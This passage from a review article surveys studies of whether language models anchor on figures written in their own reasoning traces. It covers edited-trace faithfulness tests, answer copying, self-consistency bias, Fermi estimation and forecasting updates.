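The fall was larger in the program task, from 46% to 30%, and the largest model, Qwen3-235B, went from 74% to 17%. Somov and colleagues suggest that a capable model can work out the output directly from the program and doesn't need its written steps. A grade, however, has to come from the checklist, so the strongest models followed edits to it fairly well. Models also followed edits that introduced errors into correct work more often than edits that repaired faulty work, so correcting an input may not correct the answer.

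Many of the failures to follow an edit were probably mistakes in adding up the checklist or applying the rule, rather than cases of ignoring the edit. Most of the failures disappeared when the models only had to pass their intermediate work to a tool that applied the rule.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared edits to the text with edits to the model's internal activity. Their puzzles used invented words linked by two to six facts, which the model had to follow one at a time, writing down each word it reached. When they replaced one of these words and let Qwen3-4B continue, it gave the exact answer implied by the new word in 88.2% of 873 cases. They then kept the original text but replaced the internal activity at that word with activity from a run in which the model had written the new word. At the layer they chose as their main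 result, this produced the implied answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they did this at a random position. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rates were 67.6% for text edits and 54.8% for internal edits.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the stated steps matter. But the higher figure, from text editing, seems more relevant to self-generated anchors, because a written number has its effect by being in the text the model reads. The lower figure could also be an underestimate, because replacing activity at one layer leaves the original word available to earlier layers.

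Both this study and von Recum and colleagues' used only problems that the models had already solved. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured the effect of this filter. They gave models arithmetic tasks with several linked steps, then gave them the same task in a fresh prompt with one intermediate value replaced. This edit changed the question rather than the model's own trace. When they scored every response, whether or not the model had solved the original task, four models from the GLM and DeepSeek families gave the answer implied by the new value in 44% to 56% of cases.

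GLM-5.3 did so on 507 of 1,000 tasks, or 50.7%. Among the 515 tasks it had solved in their original form, it did so on 299, or 58.1%. The filter raises the rate because solving the task and following the edit tend to go together. If *C* is 1 when the model solves the original task and *A* is 1 when it follows the edit, the difference between the two rates is

covariance of *A* and *C* / proportion of tasks solved

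which here is 0.0379 / 0.515, or 7.4 percentage points. The gap was positive in all four models but statistically reliable in only two of them.

The 50.7% is also hard to interpret as a measure of how often GLM-5.3 used the new value, because the model solved only 51.5% of the unedited tasks. Much of the shortfall from 100% could be ordinary arithmetic error. A study of estimates could not filter by correct answers in the same way, but discarding implausible final estimates could introduce a similar distortion, since those estimates may be the ones that followed the edit most closely.

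### Two faults that need opposite corrections

A figure in the trace can have too little or too much influence on the final answer. If a researcher changes the number of children on the school bus from 50 to 100 and the answer still assumes 50, the answer is unfaithful to the trace. If a model writes "perhaps 9 tonnes", works out from better information that the bus weighs 12, and then answers 10, the answer is anchored, because it stays close to a figure the model had already corrected.

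A general fix for either fault could therefore worsen the other. Somov and colleagues found that stronger instructions did little to make models follow edited work, but training them to prefer answers consistent with the edits helped considerably. If this training taught a model to rely on every number in its trace, the model would use the 100 children correctly but might adjust even less from the 9 tonnes. To avoid this, it would have to learn to distinguish inputs from attempts at the answer.

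Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, studied a problem closely related to the second fault, using questions whose answers are names and other short phrases. They altered a passage, for instance by changing the comedian Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and had a model write a trace based on it. They then restored the original passage and asked for an answer with the old trace still present. In one setup, they placed the trace in the model's own thinking section and closed that section, so the model had to answer immediately. The models they tested this way repeated the outdated conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts, depending on the model.

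The other arrangement was a new request with the question, the old trace and then the passage. The model gpt-oss-20b followed the passage in 78.0% of conflicts on one set of questions, compared with 24.0% when it answered straight from its thinking. Across three models and two sets of questions, the improvement ranged from 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points. The new request also put the passage last, and this change of order explained most of the improvement in two of the three models. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show that models defer to a thought because it is their own.

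Letting the models reason again corrected most conflicts, but telling them to verify the trace did not. This agrees with von Recum and colleagues' results, in which models had a chance to notice and correct an error. A provisional estimate may have much more influence when the model must answer immediately than when it can continue reasoning.

Li and colleagues also found that deleting the trace reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both arrangements. The benefit a model gets from its earlier reasoning is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will keep a conclusion that the evidence contradicts.

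### Copying an answer from the text

Li and colleagues' models got much of a trace's benefit from its last line, and two Qwen models kept nearly all of the benefit when the rest of the trace was removed. A model under test may therefore simply be copying the answer in that line.

In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) divided solutions to school-level word problems into thirds and corrupted one third at a time. The solutions usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting either of the others did not reduce it. Most of this drop came from altering the stated answer rather than the final reasoning steps. When Garcia removed the closing sentence from the solutions, corrupting the last third reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

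In the most direct test, the reasoning text contained correct working but a wrong final answer. Qwen 2.5-3B gave that wrong answer 63% of the time, Mistral-7B 98% and Qwen 2.5-7B 100%. Larger models gave it less often, with rates of 48% for Qwen3-14B, 30% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 and 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. The comparison across sizes is only approximate because the wording varied, and a milder closing sentence lowered Qwen 2.5-7B's rate from 100% to 59%.

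A correct last line helped the models more than correct working did. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 40% of the time when the reasoning was sound but the stated answer was wrong, and 95% of the time when the reasoning was corrupted but the stated answer was right. Who had written the solution made little difference. When the model read its own solution with the answer altered, it followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 63% for solutions it had not written.

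Whether the model followed the wrong answer depended heavily on where it appeared. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 59% of the time when Garcia put it at the end of the solution, but 2% of the time when it was in a heading above the question. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) also attributes small models' arithmetic answers largely to copying a number based on its position.

Copying of this kind can look exactly like extreme anchoring, with an index of 1, but the model is accepting a stated result as its answer, not starting from that number and adjusting too little. Garcia's models could compute when they had to. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after the first step of its own solution, the model could give fewer than 4% of the answers that it later got right, so the rest of the written working helped.

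Garcia recommends that researchers who corrupt reasoning confirm that the model can't answer from the question alone, record where the answer appears, and corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. A study of provisional estimates would also need to keep the estimates away from the end of the trace and avoid phrases such as "the answer is", or it would mostly measure copying.

### Copying, recalculation and partial adjustment

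Suppose a model's trace contains three statements about a school bus. The bus weighs perhaps 9 tonnes in all, an empty bus weighs 10 tonnes, and the children and their bags add 2 tonnes. In one copy of the trace, a researcher changes the provisional estimate from 9 tonnes to 18. In another, the researcher leaves the 9 alone and changes the weight of the empty bus from 10 tonnes to 13. The final answers, in tonnes, depend on what the model does with the text:

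| Behaviour | Unedited trace | Provisional estimate changed to 18 | Empty bus changed to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the provisional estimate | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Recalculates from the inputs | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| Adjusts partially, with a third of the weight on the provisional estimate | 11 | 14 | 13 |
| Repeats an answer formed before the trace | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The first edit alone can't distinguish a model that recalculates from one that ignores its trace, because both answer 12 whatever the provisional estimate. The second edit alone can't distinguish copying from ignoring the trace, because the answer stays the same in both cases. With both edits, all four patterns differ.

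Partial adjustment gives an anchoring index of (14 − 11) / (18 − 9), or 0.33. It also raises the answer by only 2 tonnes when the empty bus becomes 3 tonnes heavier. A faithfulness test would count this as a failure to use the new input in full, although the cause is anchoring on the 9. A model that copied the earlier figure in a third of its runs and recalculated in the rest could also produce averages of 11, 14 and 13.

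The usual ways of scoring edited traces have no category for the third row. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts responses into those that silently bypass the edit, those that correct it and those that carry the error into the answer. If a model says a figure seems high but continues anyway, its response goes into the second group when the final answer is right and the third when it is wrong. That works for arithmetic, but an estimate of 14 tonnes is only partly corrected. Somov and colleagues' grading task produces numbers, but when the edited checklist implies a grade of 4, a 5 counts as a failure just as a 6 does. Their responses could be rescored to see how many grades fell in between.

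Even with the right scoring, a single edit may not last, because the model can return to the original 9. Macar and colleagues count how many times they have to remove an idea before it stops coming back, and call this its *resilience*. They then calculate the idea's importance from traces in which it is entirely absent. Applying this method to a planted estimate would mean keeping only the continuations that never return to 9, which would exclude some in which the model had rejected the planted 18. It would be safer to report all the continuations and how often the 9 returned.

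No published study appears to have varied a provisional estimate inside a reasoning trace and measured how far the final numeric estimate moved. Betley and colleagues did the most closely related work. They extracted successive estimates of uncertain quantities, but they changed the prompt and only observed the estimates. The studies that did edit traces measured effects on names, lists, categories or whether an answer was right. Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing techniques, using planted numbers or branching to get different first estimates and then leaving the model enough room to reconsider.

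### How much a visible figure mattered

These experiments make it risky to judge a figure's influence from how a trace treats it, because the figure may have mattered more than the text suggests. Small models in Garcia's tests followed a wrong closing number despite correct working that contradicted it, and Hao and colleagues' models gave false explanations for choices that a sentence in their traces had caused. If a trace mentions 9 tonnes once, moves on to other considerations and ends at 10, the model's explanation of how it chose 10 would not rule out an influence from the 9.

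A figure in the written reasoning may also have less influence on the answer than it appears to. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted single steps, cut off everything after them, and measured the margin by which a model preferred the right answer to the best wrong one. On arithmetic problems, two models lost more than 96% of this margin on average, so the written steps were essential. On a logic task, Gemma-2-9B's margin grew by about half, even though the model was 99% accurate with its reasoning intact. The written steps had apparently interfered with an answer the model could reach without them.

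The reasoning text also doesn't always show when a model has disregarded a figure. In examples from *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), some models labelled a planted arithmetic error a typo and recalculated, while another changed its approach without identifying the error. The text in the second case would contain an uncorrected wrong number, even though the answer did not depend on it.

A reader who doubts a figure in an open-weight model's trace can change it and rerun the rest of the trace. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiment because the public can't access those models' full traces, so generally only the developer can run this check on them.

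## Experiments in which a model revises its own estimate

Researchers can also vary what a model sees of its earlier writing without editing a trace. They let the model answer, then ask the question again with its first answer either shown or hidden. If the second answer depends on whether the first is visible, the visible text must be causing the difference.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment, run mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. The model had to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, and replied with a letter and no reasoning. A second prompt repeated the question and either showed this reply or put "xx" in its place. It also included advice attributed to another language model, with a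 stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was blank. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could combine every kind of advice with every accuracy. The model answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

| Advice | Second answer differed, first answer hidden | Second answer differed, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | About 12% | 0% |
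| Agreeing | Near 0% | 0% |
| Opposing | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

(The 12% is not a published figure but follows from the averages.)

When the first answer was hidden and the advice was blank, the model was in effect answering afresh, and about one answer in eight changed by chance. No answers changed when the model could see its first answer. Psychologists call the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it *choice-supportive bias*. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues had earlier tested 19 models for it, using memory and evaluation tasks adapted from human studies.

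A model that sticks to its first answer is biased only if it gives that answer more weight than it deserves. Here the answer deserved no weight, because it contained no information that the model couldn't work out again from the question. Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probabilities it assigned to the two letters. With blank advice, its final confidence in the first answer should have equalled its initial confidence. The average difference was 0.001 when the first answer was hidden, but final confidence was 0.21 too high when it was shown.

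This is stronger evidence than the reasoning traces in which models returned to a wrong answer, because here the researchers added or removed only the answer.

### Recall, copying and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the effect. The first was that the model kept the visible answer because it had to recall everything else from training. To test this, they invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the model only had to look up the right one. It still changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the first answer was shown and 33.2% when it was hidden, about the same difference as before.

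The second explanation was that the model simply copied its first answer. To test this, the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the substituted answer 74.5% of the time but its own answer only 8.8% of the time, so it must have been processing the question again. This rules out blind copying, but the model may still copy a visible answer when it is uncertain, as it often was about latitudes.

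In the third test, the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the earlier answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favors consistency with its own answers and does not simply anchor on any earlier response. If so, it gives more weight to its own answer when it should give more to another model's, which could contain information that its own does not. However, the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have led Gemma to disregard the answer.

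Garcia found that a small Qwen model followed a wrong final answer about equally often in its own solutions and in solutions it had not written. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' result, but Garcia changed who had actually written the text, whereas Kumaran and colleagues changed only what the prompt said about who wrote it. Both results make sense if a model responds to the stated author and is poor at recognising the real one. A number planted in a reasoning trace would then have the same influence as one the model generated, since everything in a trace is presented as the model's own.

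The effect also appeared in larger models. Showing the first answer lowered the rate of changed answers by 16.7 percentage points in Gemma 3 27B and 15.3 in GPT-4o. In o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the rate fell from 42.6% to 18.1%, although cost limited that test to 150 questions per condition. Reasoning before the second answer evidently did not remove the effect in that model.

### Too much weight on opposing advice

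The same models also gave way too easily when the adviser disagreed. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should fall by 17 points and the model should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B lowered its confidence by an average of 2.58 times the correct amount. In this example, that would be a fall of about 43 points, to 0.37, and the model would switch. Advice that agreed with the model had almost exactly the right effect, at 1.1 times the correct amount.

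Even advice no better than a coin toss could change the model's answer. When an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question disagreed, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to defer to other people's views. They add that a simple tendency to please should also make models overreact to agreement, which they did not find.

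The two errors act in opposite directions and can partly cancel. After opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B was underconfident by 0.30 when its first answer was hidden but overconfident by only 0.09 when it was shown. Removing the first answer's influence would therefore have made its confidence less accurate in this situation. Showing the first answer made little difference to GPT-4o, which switched after opposing advice in 83.8% of cases when the answer was shown and 87.9% when it was hidden.

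Models may overreact to contrary opinions yet underreact to contrary facts. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a yes-or-no judgment when new information weakens the case for it. GPT-5.1 correctly changed from yes to no only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B showed almost no such bias with thinking mode on, so reasoning may help more when a model receives a new fact than when it receives only an adviser's opinion.

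All of these experiments made the model choose between fixed answers. It could keep its first answer or drop it, but could not move part of the way, so the results show that models favour answers they generated themselves, but not that they adjust insufficiently. To show insufficient adjustment, an experiment must let the model give any number.

### Error that a second attempt repeats

Fortuna and Bertalanič had 15 open-weight models answer 529 Fermi problems many times each. These problems ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up. In part of the study, the models then revised their answers. To interpret the revisions, we need to know what kind of error a second attempt could remove.

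The researchers measured error in orders of magnitude, by subtracting the logarithm (base 10) of the true value from that of the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has an error of −1. They then split each error into two parts:

error = the model's average error on that question + the deviation of this particular answer

Suppose the true value is 1,000,000 and a model answers 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 on three occasions. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the errors are about −1.3, −1 and −0.7. They average −1, with deviations of −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Averaging the answers on this scale cancels the deviations and gives 100,000, which is still a tenth of the true value because all three answers share the average error of −1.

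Let *A* be the variance of the shared part from question to question and *B* the variance of the deviations. If a model has no overall tendency to guess high or low, the expected squared error of an average of *N* answers is

*A* + *B* / *N*

More answers reduce only the second term. In the median model, *A* made up 90.6% of the total variance, so thirty answers were worth about as much as 1.1 answers with independent errors. If the models had been right on average for each question, thirty answers would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%, compared with the 1.7% mentioned earlier.

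The same limit applies to revision, so if a second attempt fails to improve an estimate, the first figure is not necessarily to blame.

### What happened when the models revised

In the self-revision test, each model revised its answer twice, and each time it was given the question and its previous answer. Error fell by 0.029 orders of magnitude (95% interval 0.015 to 0.043), a factor of about 1.07. The models' average error was more than two orders of magnitude, a factor of over 100. Models that were also given answers from other copies of themselves improved by 0.021, so sharing answers added nothing to the improvement from revision alone.

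The researchers told the models to keep their estimates unless they found a concrete mistake, such as a wrong unit or a lost power of ten, so this small gain isn't evidence that the models were stuck on their first figures. The prompt was adapted from the group version and still mentioned teammates' estimates, followed by a statement that none were available.

The models changed a fair number of their answers, and the answers became more spread out as a result. The middle half of a model's answers to a typical question spanned a factor of about 1.7 before revision and about 2.7 afterwards. The revised answers were not much closer to the truth.

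The study also does not test anchoring on written reasoning. The researchers switched off the models' thinking modes and required the final answer on the first line, followed by the rationale, so nothing in the rationale could affect that answer. Later rounds could show whether an earlier answer influenced a revised one, but the researchers reported changes in error and spread, not how much each revised answer depended on the previous one.

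Their data might still allow that comparison. Because the number comes first, all of a model's initial answers to a question follow the same text, as in a branching experiment, and only chance determines which copies start with a higher figure. Other researchers could check whether those copies also finished higher, and calculate an anchoring index. The instruction to keep the estimate would inflate the index, and several models varied their first answers too little to contribute much.

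### Compression towards the middle

Every model in the study showed central compression. For each model, the researchers fitted a line relating its typical error on a question to the logarithm of the true value. All 15 slopes were negative, from −0.21 to −0.48, and the median model had no bias when the true value was about two million (10^6.3).

With a slope of −0.37, the median of the 15, a quantity of 10 billion would get an estimate of about 430 million, 23 times too low. A quantity of 100 would get about 3,900, 39 times too high. The line behind both figures is

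log(estimate) = 0.63 × log(true value) + 0.37 × log(two million)

Insufficient adjustment would also produce this pattern if a model began every problem at two million and covered 63% of the distance to the truth, so the errors alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Lieder and colleagues inferred a starting point for their bus passengers from the same kind of pattern. One could as easily do so here, but there is no sign that these models started from two million when asked about the weight of a bus.

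Uncertainty is a simpler explanation. Someone who knows little about a quantity does best to guess a fairly typical value, which will be too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. Sensible estimates therefore show some compression when compared with the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič also fitted the reverse relationship, predicting the true value from the estimate, and found a slope below one, so the best simple correction would move extreme estimates further towards the middle. By this standard, the models' estimates were already too extreme, and a prompt that urged the models to adjust further from the middle could make their estimates worse.

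Compression also explained only a modest part of the error, 17% of the shared component in the median model. The rest was specific to each question, and different models tended to make the same mistakes.

### Asking for a starting figure

Jhang tested supplied anchors using random numbers, and also examined prompts that made models write a starting figure of their own. One prompt asked for a point estimate, then five candidate values in ascending order, each with a weight. The score came from the weighted average of the candidates, so the point estimate mattered only if it influenced them. Another prompt, which closely resembles a written version of anchoring and adjustment, had three labelled lines: a prior, the shift that the evidence called for, and the final estimate.

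The experiments used two kinds of problem, both with exact answers. In the first, the model had to work out a probability from a short story that gave a base rate and the accuracy of a test. Suppose 10% of people have a condition, and the test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having the condition. On the three lines, a model should write 10, a shift of 40 and a final 50. A final answer of 30 would be insufficient adjustment. The second kind of problem asked for the overall rate in a population that was 60% one group and 40% another.

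In a pilot with only four stories, both formats looked promising. GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 percentage points with one direct estimate, 7.3 with the point estimate first, and 6.4 with the three lines. For Qwen3-8B, putting the point estimate first reduced the error from 29.9 points to 14.8.

The next experiment used eight stories and six mixture questions, and asked for each answer on five different numerical scales. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

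| Model | Stories: direct | Stories: point first | Stories: prior, shift, final | Mixtures: direct | Mixtures: point first | Mixtures: prior, shift, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 11.1 | 9.9 | 15.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.7 | 19.3 | 25.4 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 28.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | 24.1 | 25.7 | 16.7 | 14.9 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
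| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 13.6 | 29.8 |

The pilot's results mostly did not replicate. Both formats now made GPT-4o-mini worse on the stories, and the gain from the point estimate nearly disappeared for Qwen3-8B. The three lines helped Nemotron on both kinds of problem, but more than doubled the errors of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B on mixtures. Jhang attributes those errors to shifts that were too large, the opposite of insufficient adjustment. With so few distinct questions, one or two bad answers can move an average by several points, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

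Jhang then preregistered a larger test of the point estimate, with 12 stories and four models. The prompts independently varied whether the model wrote a point estimate first and whether it had to put the candidates in ascending order. Writing the point estimate changed the average error by −0.17 percentage points, with an interval from −1.6 to +1.4, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely, at least for these models and stories.

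It is unclear whether the opening figure influenced the candidates, since the same belief could have produced both. To find out, Jhang would have had to compare runs in which the same model opened with different figures for the same story.

### When a starting figure helps

Writing figures first helped most when a known rule connected them to the answer. In another preregistered test, Jhang compared direct estimates with step-by-step arithmetic and with lists of candidates, in the same four models. These are the average errors in percentage points:

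| Format | Stories | Mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several candidates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several candidates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

A model that writes 10% and 90% and multiplies them is using those figures as inputs. The three-line format also starts with a legitimate input, the base rate, but then requires a shift without including a way to calculate it. The models still had to guess the hard part of the problem, which may be why the format helped one model and misled others.

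Fermi problems differ because the factors themselves are guesses. Fortuna and Bertalanič had models list their factors before answering and used a calculator to multiply them. The calculator removed arithmetic mistakes but also forced the answer to equal the product of the written factors. Average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the share of answers wrong by a factor of more than 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Five factors that are each three times too high make the product 243 times too high. A model that guesses the total directly can avoid such an error because its guess partly reflects which totals are plausible.

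Milder encouragement to break the problem down may help. Six models were tested with both a plainer prompt and one that recommended a chain of factors and warned about units. Their error was 0.20 orders of magnitude lower with the second prompt. The prompts differed in several ways, and because both asked for the answer first, written factors can't explain the gain. In another test, five models worked from a rotating set of templates, which lowered the error of their combined answers by 0.10, but this result was not statistically reliable after correction for the number of tests.

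One of those templates directly instructs the model to anchor and adjust. The model must name a similar quantity whose size it knows, judge how much larger or smaller the target is, and base the whole estimate on that single comparison. Epley and Gilovich's participants did much the same when they started from 1776. The researchers reported only the combined effect of the templates, so we don't know whether this one helped.

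Averaging five fresh answers from one model reduced error by about 0.03 orders of magnitude, much the same as self-revision. A team of five different models of similar accuracy had 0.14 orders of magnitude less error than teams of copies of a single model. Different models make partly different mistakes, and a model can't get that variety by revising its own estimate. Even so, the mixed team was not reliably better than a team of copies of its best member.

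The calculator result also suggests that an answer should not always follow the figures written before it. Suppose a model's factors for the school bus multiply to 40 tonnes, but it answers 15 because 40 seems too heavy for a bus. A faithfulness test would mark the answer as inconsistent with the working, and an anchoring test might show a bias towards some familiar weight, but 15 is much closer than 40 to the bus's true weight.

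## Forecasting from a starting probability

Forecasters learn to write down a starting figure deliberately, usually a *base rate*, which is the frequency of similar events in the past. Someone forecasting whether a particular airline will go bankrupt this year would first ask what share of airlines go bankrupt in a typical year, and only then look at this airline's debts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner popularised this advice in their book *Superforecasting*. A forecaster who starts with the details of a case can easily turn them into a convincing story and may never check the base rate.

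This procedure deliberately creates a self-generated anchor. A base rate, unlike 1776 in the question about Washington, is a sensible forecast for anyone who knows nothing else about the case, so the final forecast should depend on it. But the forecaster may then give too little weight to the other evidence.

### How far one piece of evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the right size for the adjustment. It is easiest to apply to *odds*, the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Suppose the base rate is 10% and the forecaster learns something that is four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't.

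- Starting odds: 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111
- New odds: 0.111 × 4 = 0.444
- New probability: 0.444 / 1.444 = 0.31

A forecaster who stops at 18% has moved in the right direction but adjusted too little. The odds at 18% are about 0.22, only twice the starting odds, so this forecaster has treated the evidence as half as strong as it was.

That verdict assumes the factor of four is correct. If the evidence is a newspaper article that mostly repeats a report the forecaster has already counted, the true factor may be nearer two, and 18% would be about right. In real forecasting nobody knows the true factor, so researchers need another way to judge whether an update is correct.

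### Updates compared with a human crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used human forecasters as the standard. They took yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities into a community forecast. New comments on a question often follow a real development, so for each comment they searched the previous week's news and chose the article closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs.

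The study tested three small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and three ordinary models of the same sizes and families. Each model rated an event's likelihood from 1 to 10 as of the question's date, then again as of the date of a news item, with that item in the prompt. An update counted as correct if it matched the change in the community forecast.

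The models' ratings matched the direction of that change (up, down or none) in 22% to 35% of cases. Random guessing among the three would match a third of the time. The reasoning models did better than their ordinary counterparts. When the researchers asked directly whether the news should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd in 47% and 49% of cases. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models often recognise the right direction but change their probabilities by far too little.

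The low agreement may be partly due to the scale. A model with only ten ratings can't express a move from 10% to 14%, and the researchers counted even tiny changes in the community forecast as changes. It is also hard to tell whether the models updated too little or too much, because the main measure, the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, grows in both cases. All six models were, on average, further from the crowd after the news than before it. This would happen if the crowd moved and the models mostly didn't, but also if the models moved the wrong way.

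A model that kept its starting probability may have had good reason to, because it saw only one news item, while the crowd's change reflects everything forecasters learned between the opening of the question and that news. But missing information is probably not the whole explanation. Showing the models all the earlier news items as well did not help, and it made the two larger reasoning models worse.

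More importantly, the two ratings came from separate prompts, and the second prompt did not include the first rating, so these models can't have under-reacted because of a pull towards a figure they had written. Yuan and colleagues also tried adding the current community forecast to the prompt. This supplied anchor was well worth following, but adding it brought no measurable improvement.

### Telling a model how to start

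If models neglect base rates, telling them to start with one should improve their forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested this instruction as one of 37 prompts, comparing them with a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5) answered 100 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

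The measure of accuracy was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. Four of the prompts bear on anchoring:

| Prompt | Instruction | Change in Brier score, main analysis | Change in Brier score, simpler analysis | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
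|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Give a probability | – | – | 13.4 points |
| Base rate first | Start from the frequency of similar events and adjust | −0.011 | −0.016* | 15.9 points |
| Frequency | Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 | −0.019* | 15.2 points |
| Bayesian | State a prior and revise it after each piece of information | +0.030* | +0.025* | 19.9 points |
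| Anti-anchoring | Don't let initial values or assumptions influence the forecast | +0.001 | −0.005 | 11.9 points |

(An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. The main analysis allowed for differences between questions and between models, and the simpler one did not.)

The two base-rate prompts helped slightly at best, and the benefit was reliable only in the simpler analysis. In a second study, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, no combination of prompts reliably beat the plain request.

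The Bayesian prompt surprisingly did harm, even though it asks for much the same procedure as the base-rate prompt in more detail. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the reasoning behind it. The prompt also supplied no evidence, so the models had to come up with each "new piece of information" themselves and may have counted overlapping facts several times. Of all 38 prompts, this one produced the forecasts furthest from 50%. The models may have adjusted too much, or they may have started from an extreme prior and adjusted too little, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Jhang's format of prior, shift and final forecast also left models to guess the adjustment.

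The anti-anchoring prompt left accuracy almost unchanged and produced the forecasts closest to 50%. It may be poor advice for a forecaster, because an initial value from a good base rate should influence the answer.

### Carrying a probability through a search

The models in these experiments gave each forecast in a single reply. Newer systems search the web over many steps and record a probability along the way, so the model sees its own earlier figure each time it revises. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as a search, and updates a *belief state* that contains a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against, and open questions. A run lasts at most ten steps, and the system averages the forecasts from five separate runs.

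Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions and scored it with the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the mean Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50. Murphy also ran the system without the belief state. Including it raised the index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no reliable difference for GPT-5.4.

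Carrying early probabilities forward didn't lower accuracy on average, although it should have if models stuck to poor ones. But the belief state also includes a summary of the evidence, which could account for the whole benefit and could even mask some harm caused by the probability. None of the ablations removed only the probability and kept the summary.

The gains came mainly from questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The prompt for these questions included the current price. Repeating that price scores 81.5, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.9 without the belief state and 84.2 with it. The model therefore lost accuracy by moving away from the price when it had no belief state. Its forecasts also agreed much more closely across separate runs when it had one. The belief state may have kept the forecast nearer to the price until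 the model found a good reason to move away, in which case a stronger pull towards a number improved the result.

In another test, the system kept only the question, the latest belief state and the newest search result at each step. The carried probability should have more influence when the evidence behind it is gone. On the 92 questions with complete results, the index was 2.4 points higher without the older results (95% interval −0.2 to 4.4). Relying on the carried belief state therefore probably doesn't cause serious harm, but the test doesn't establish a benefit.

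Murphy also replaced the model's own revisions with a form of Bayes' rule. A language model rated how typical each search result would look if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and the system used the two ratings to update the odds. Some versions also showed this model the belief state, with the probability removed so that the current forecast could not influence the ratings. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own revisions and 63.1 for never updating.

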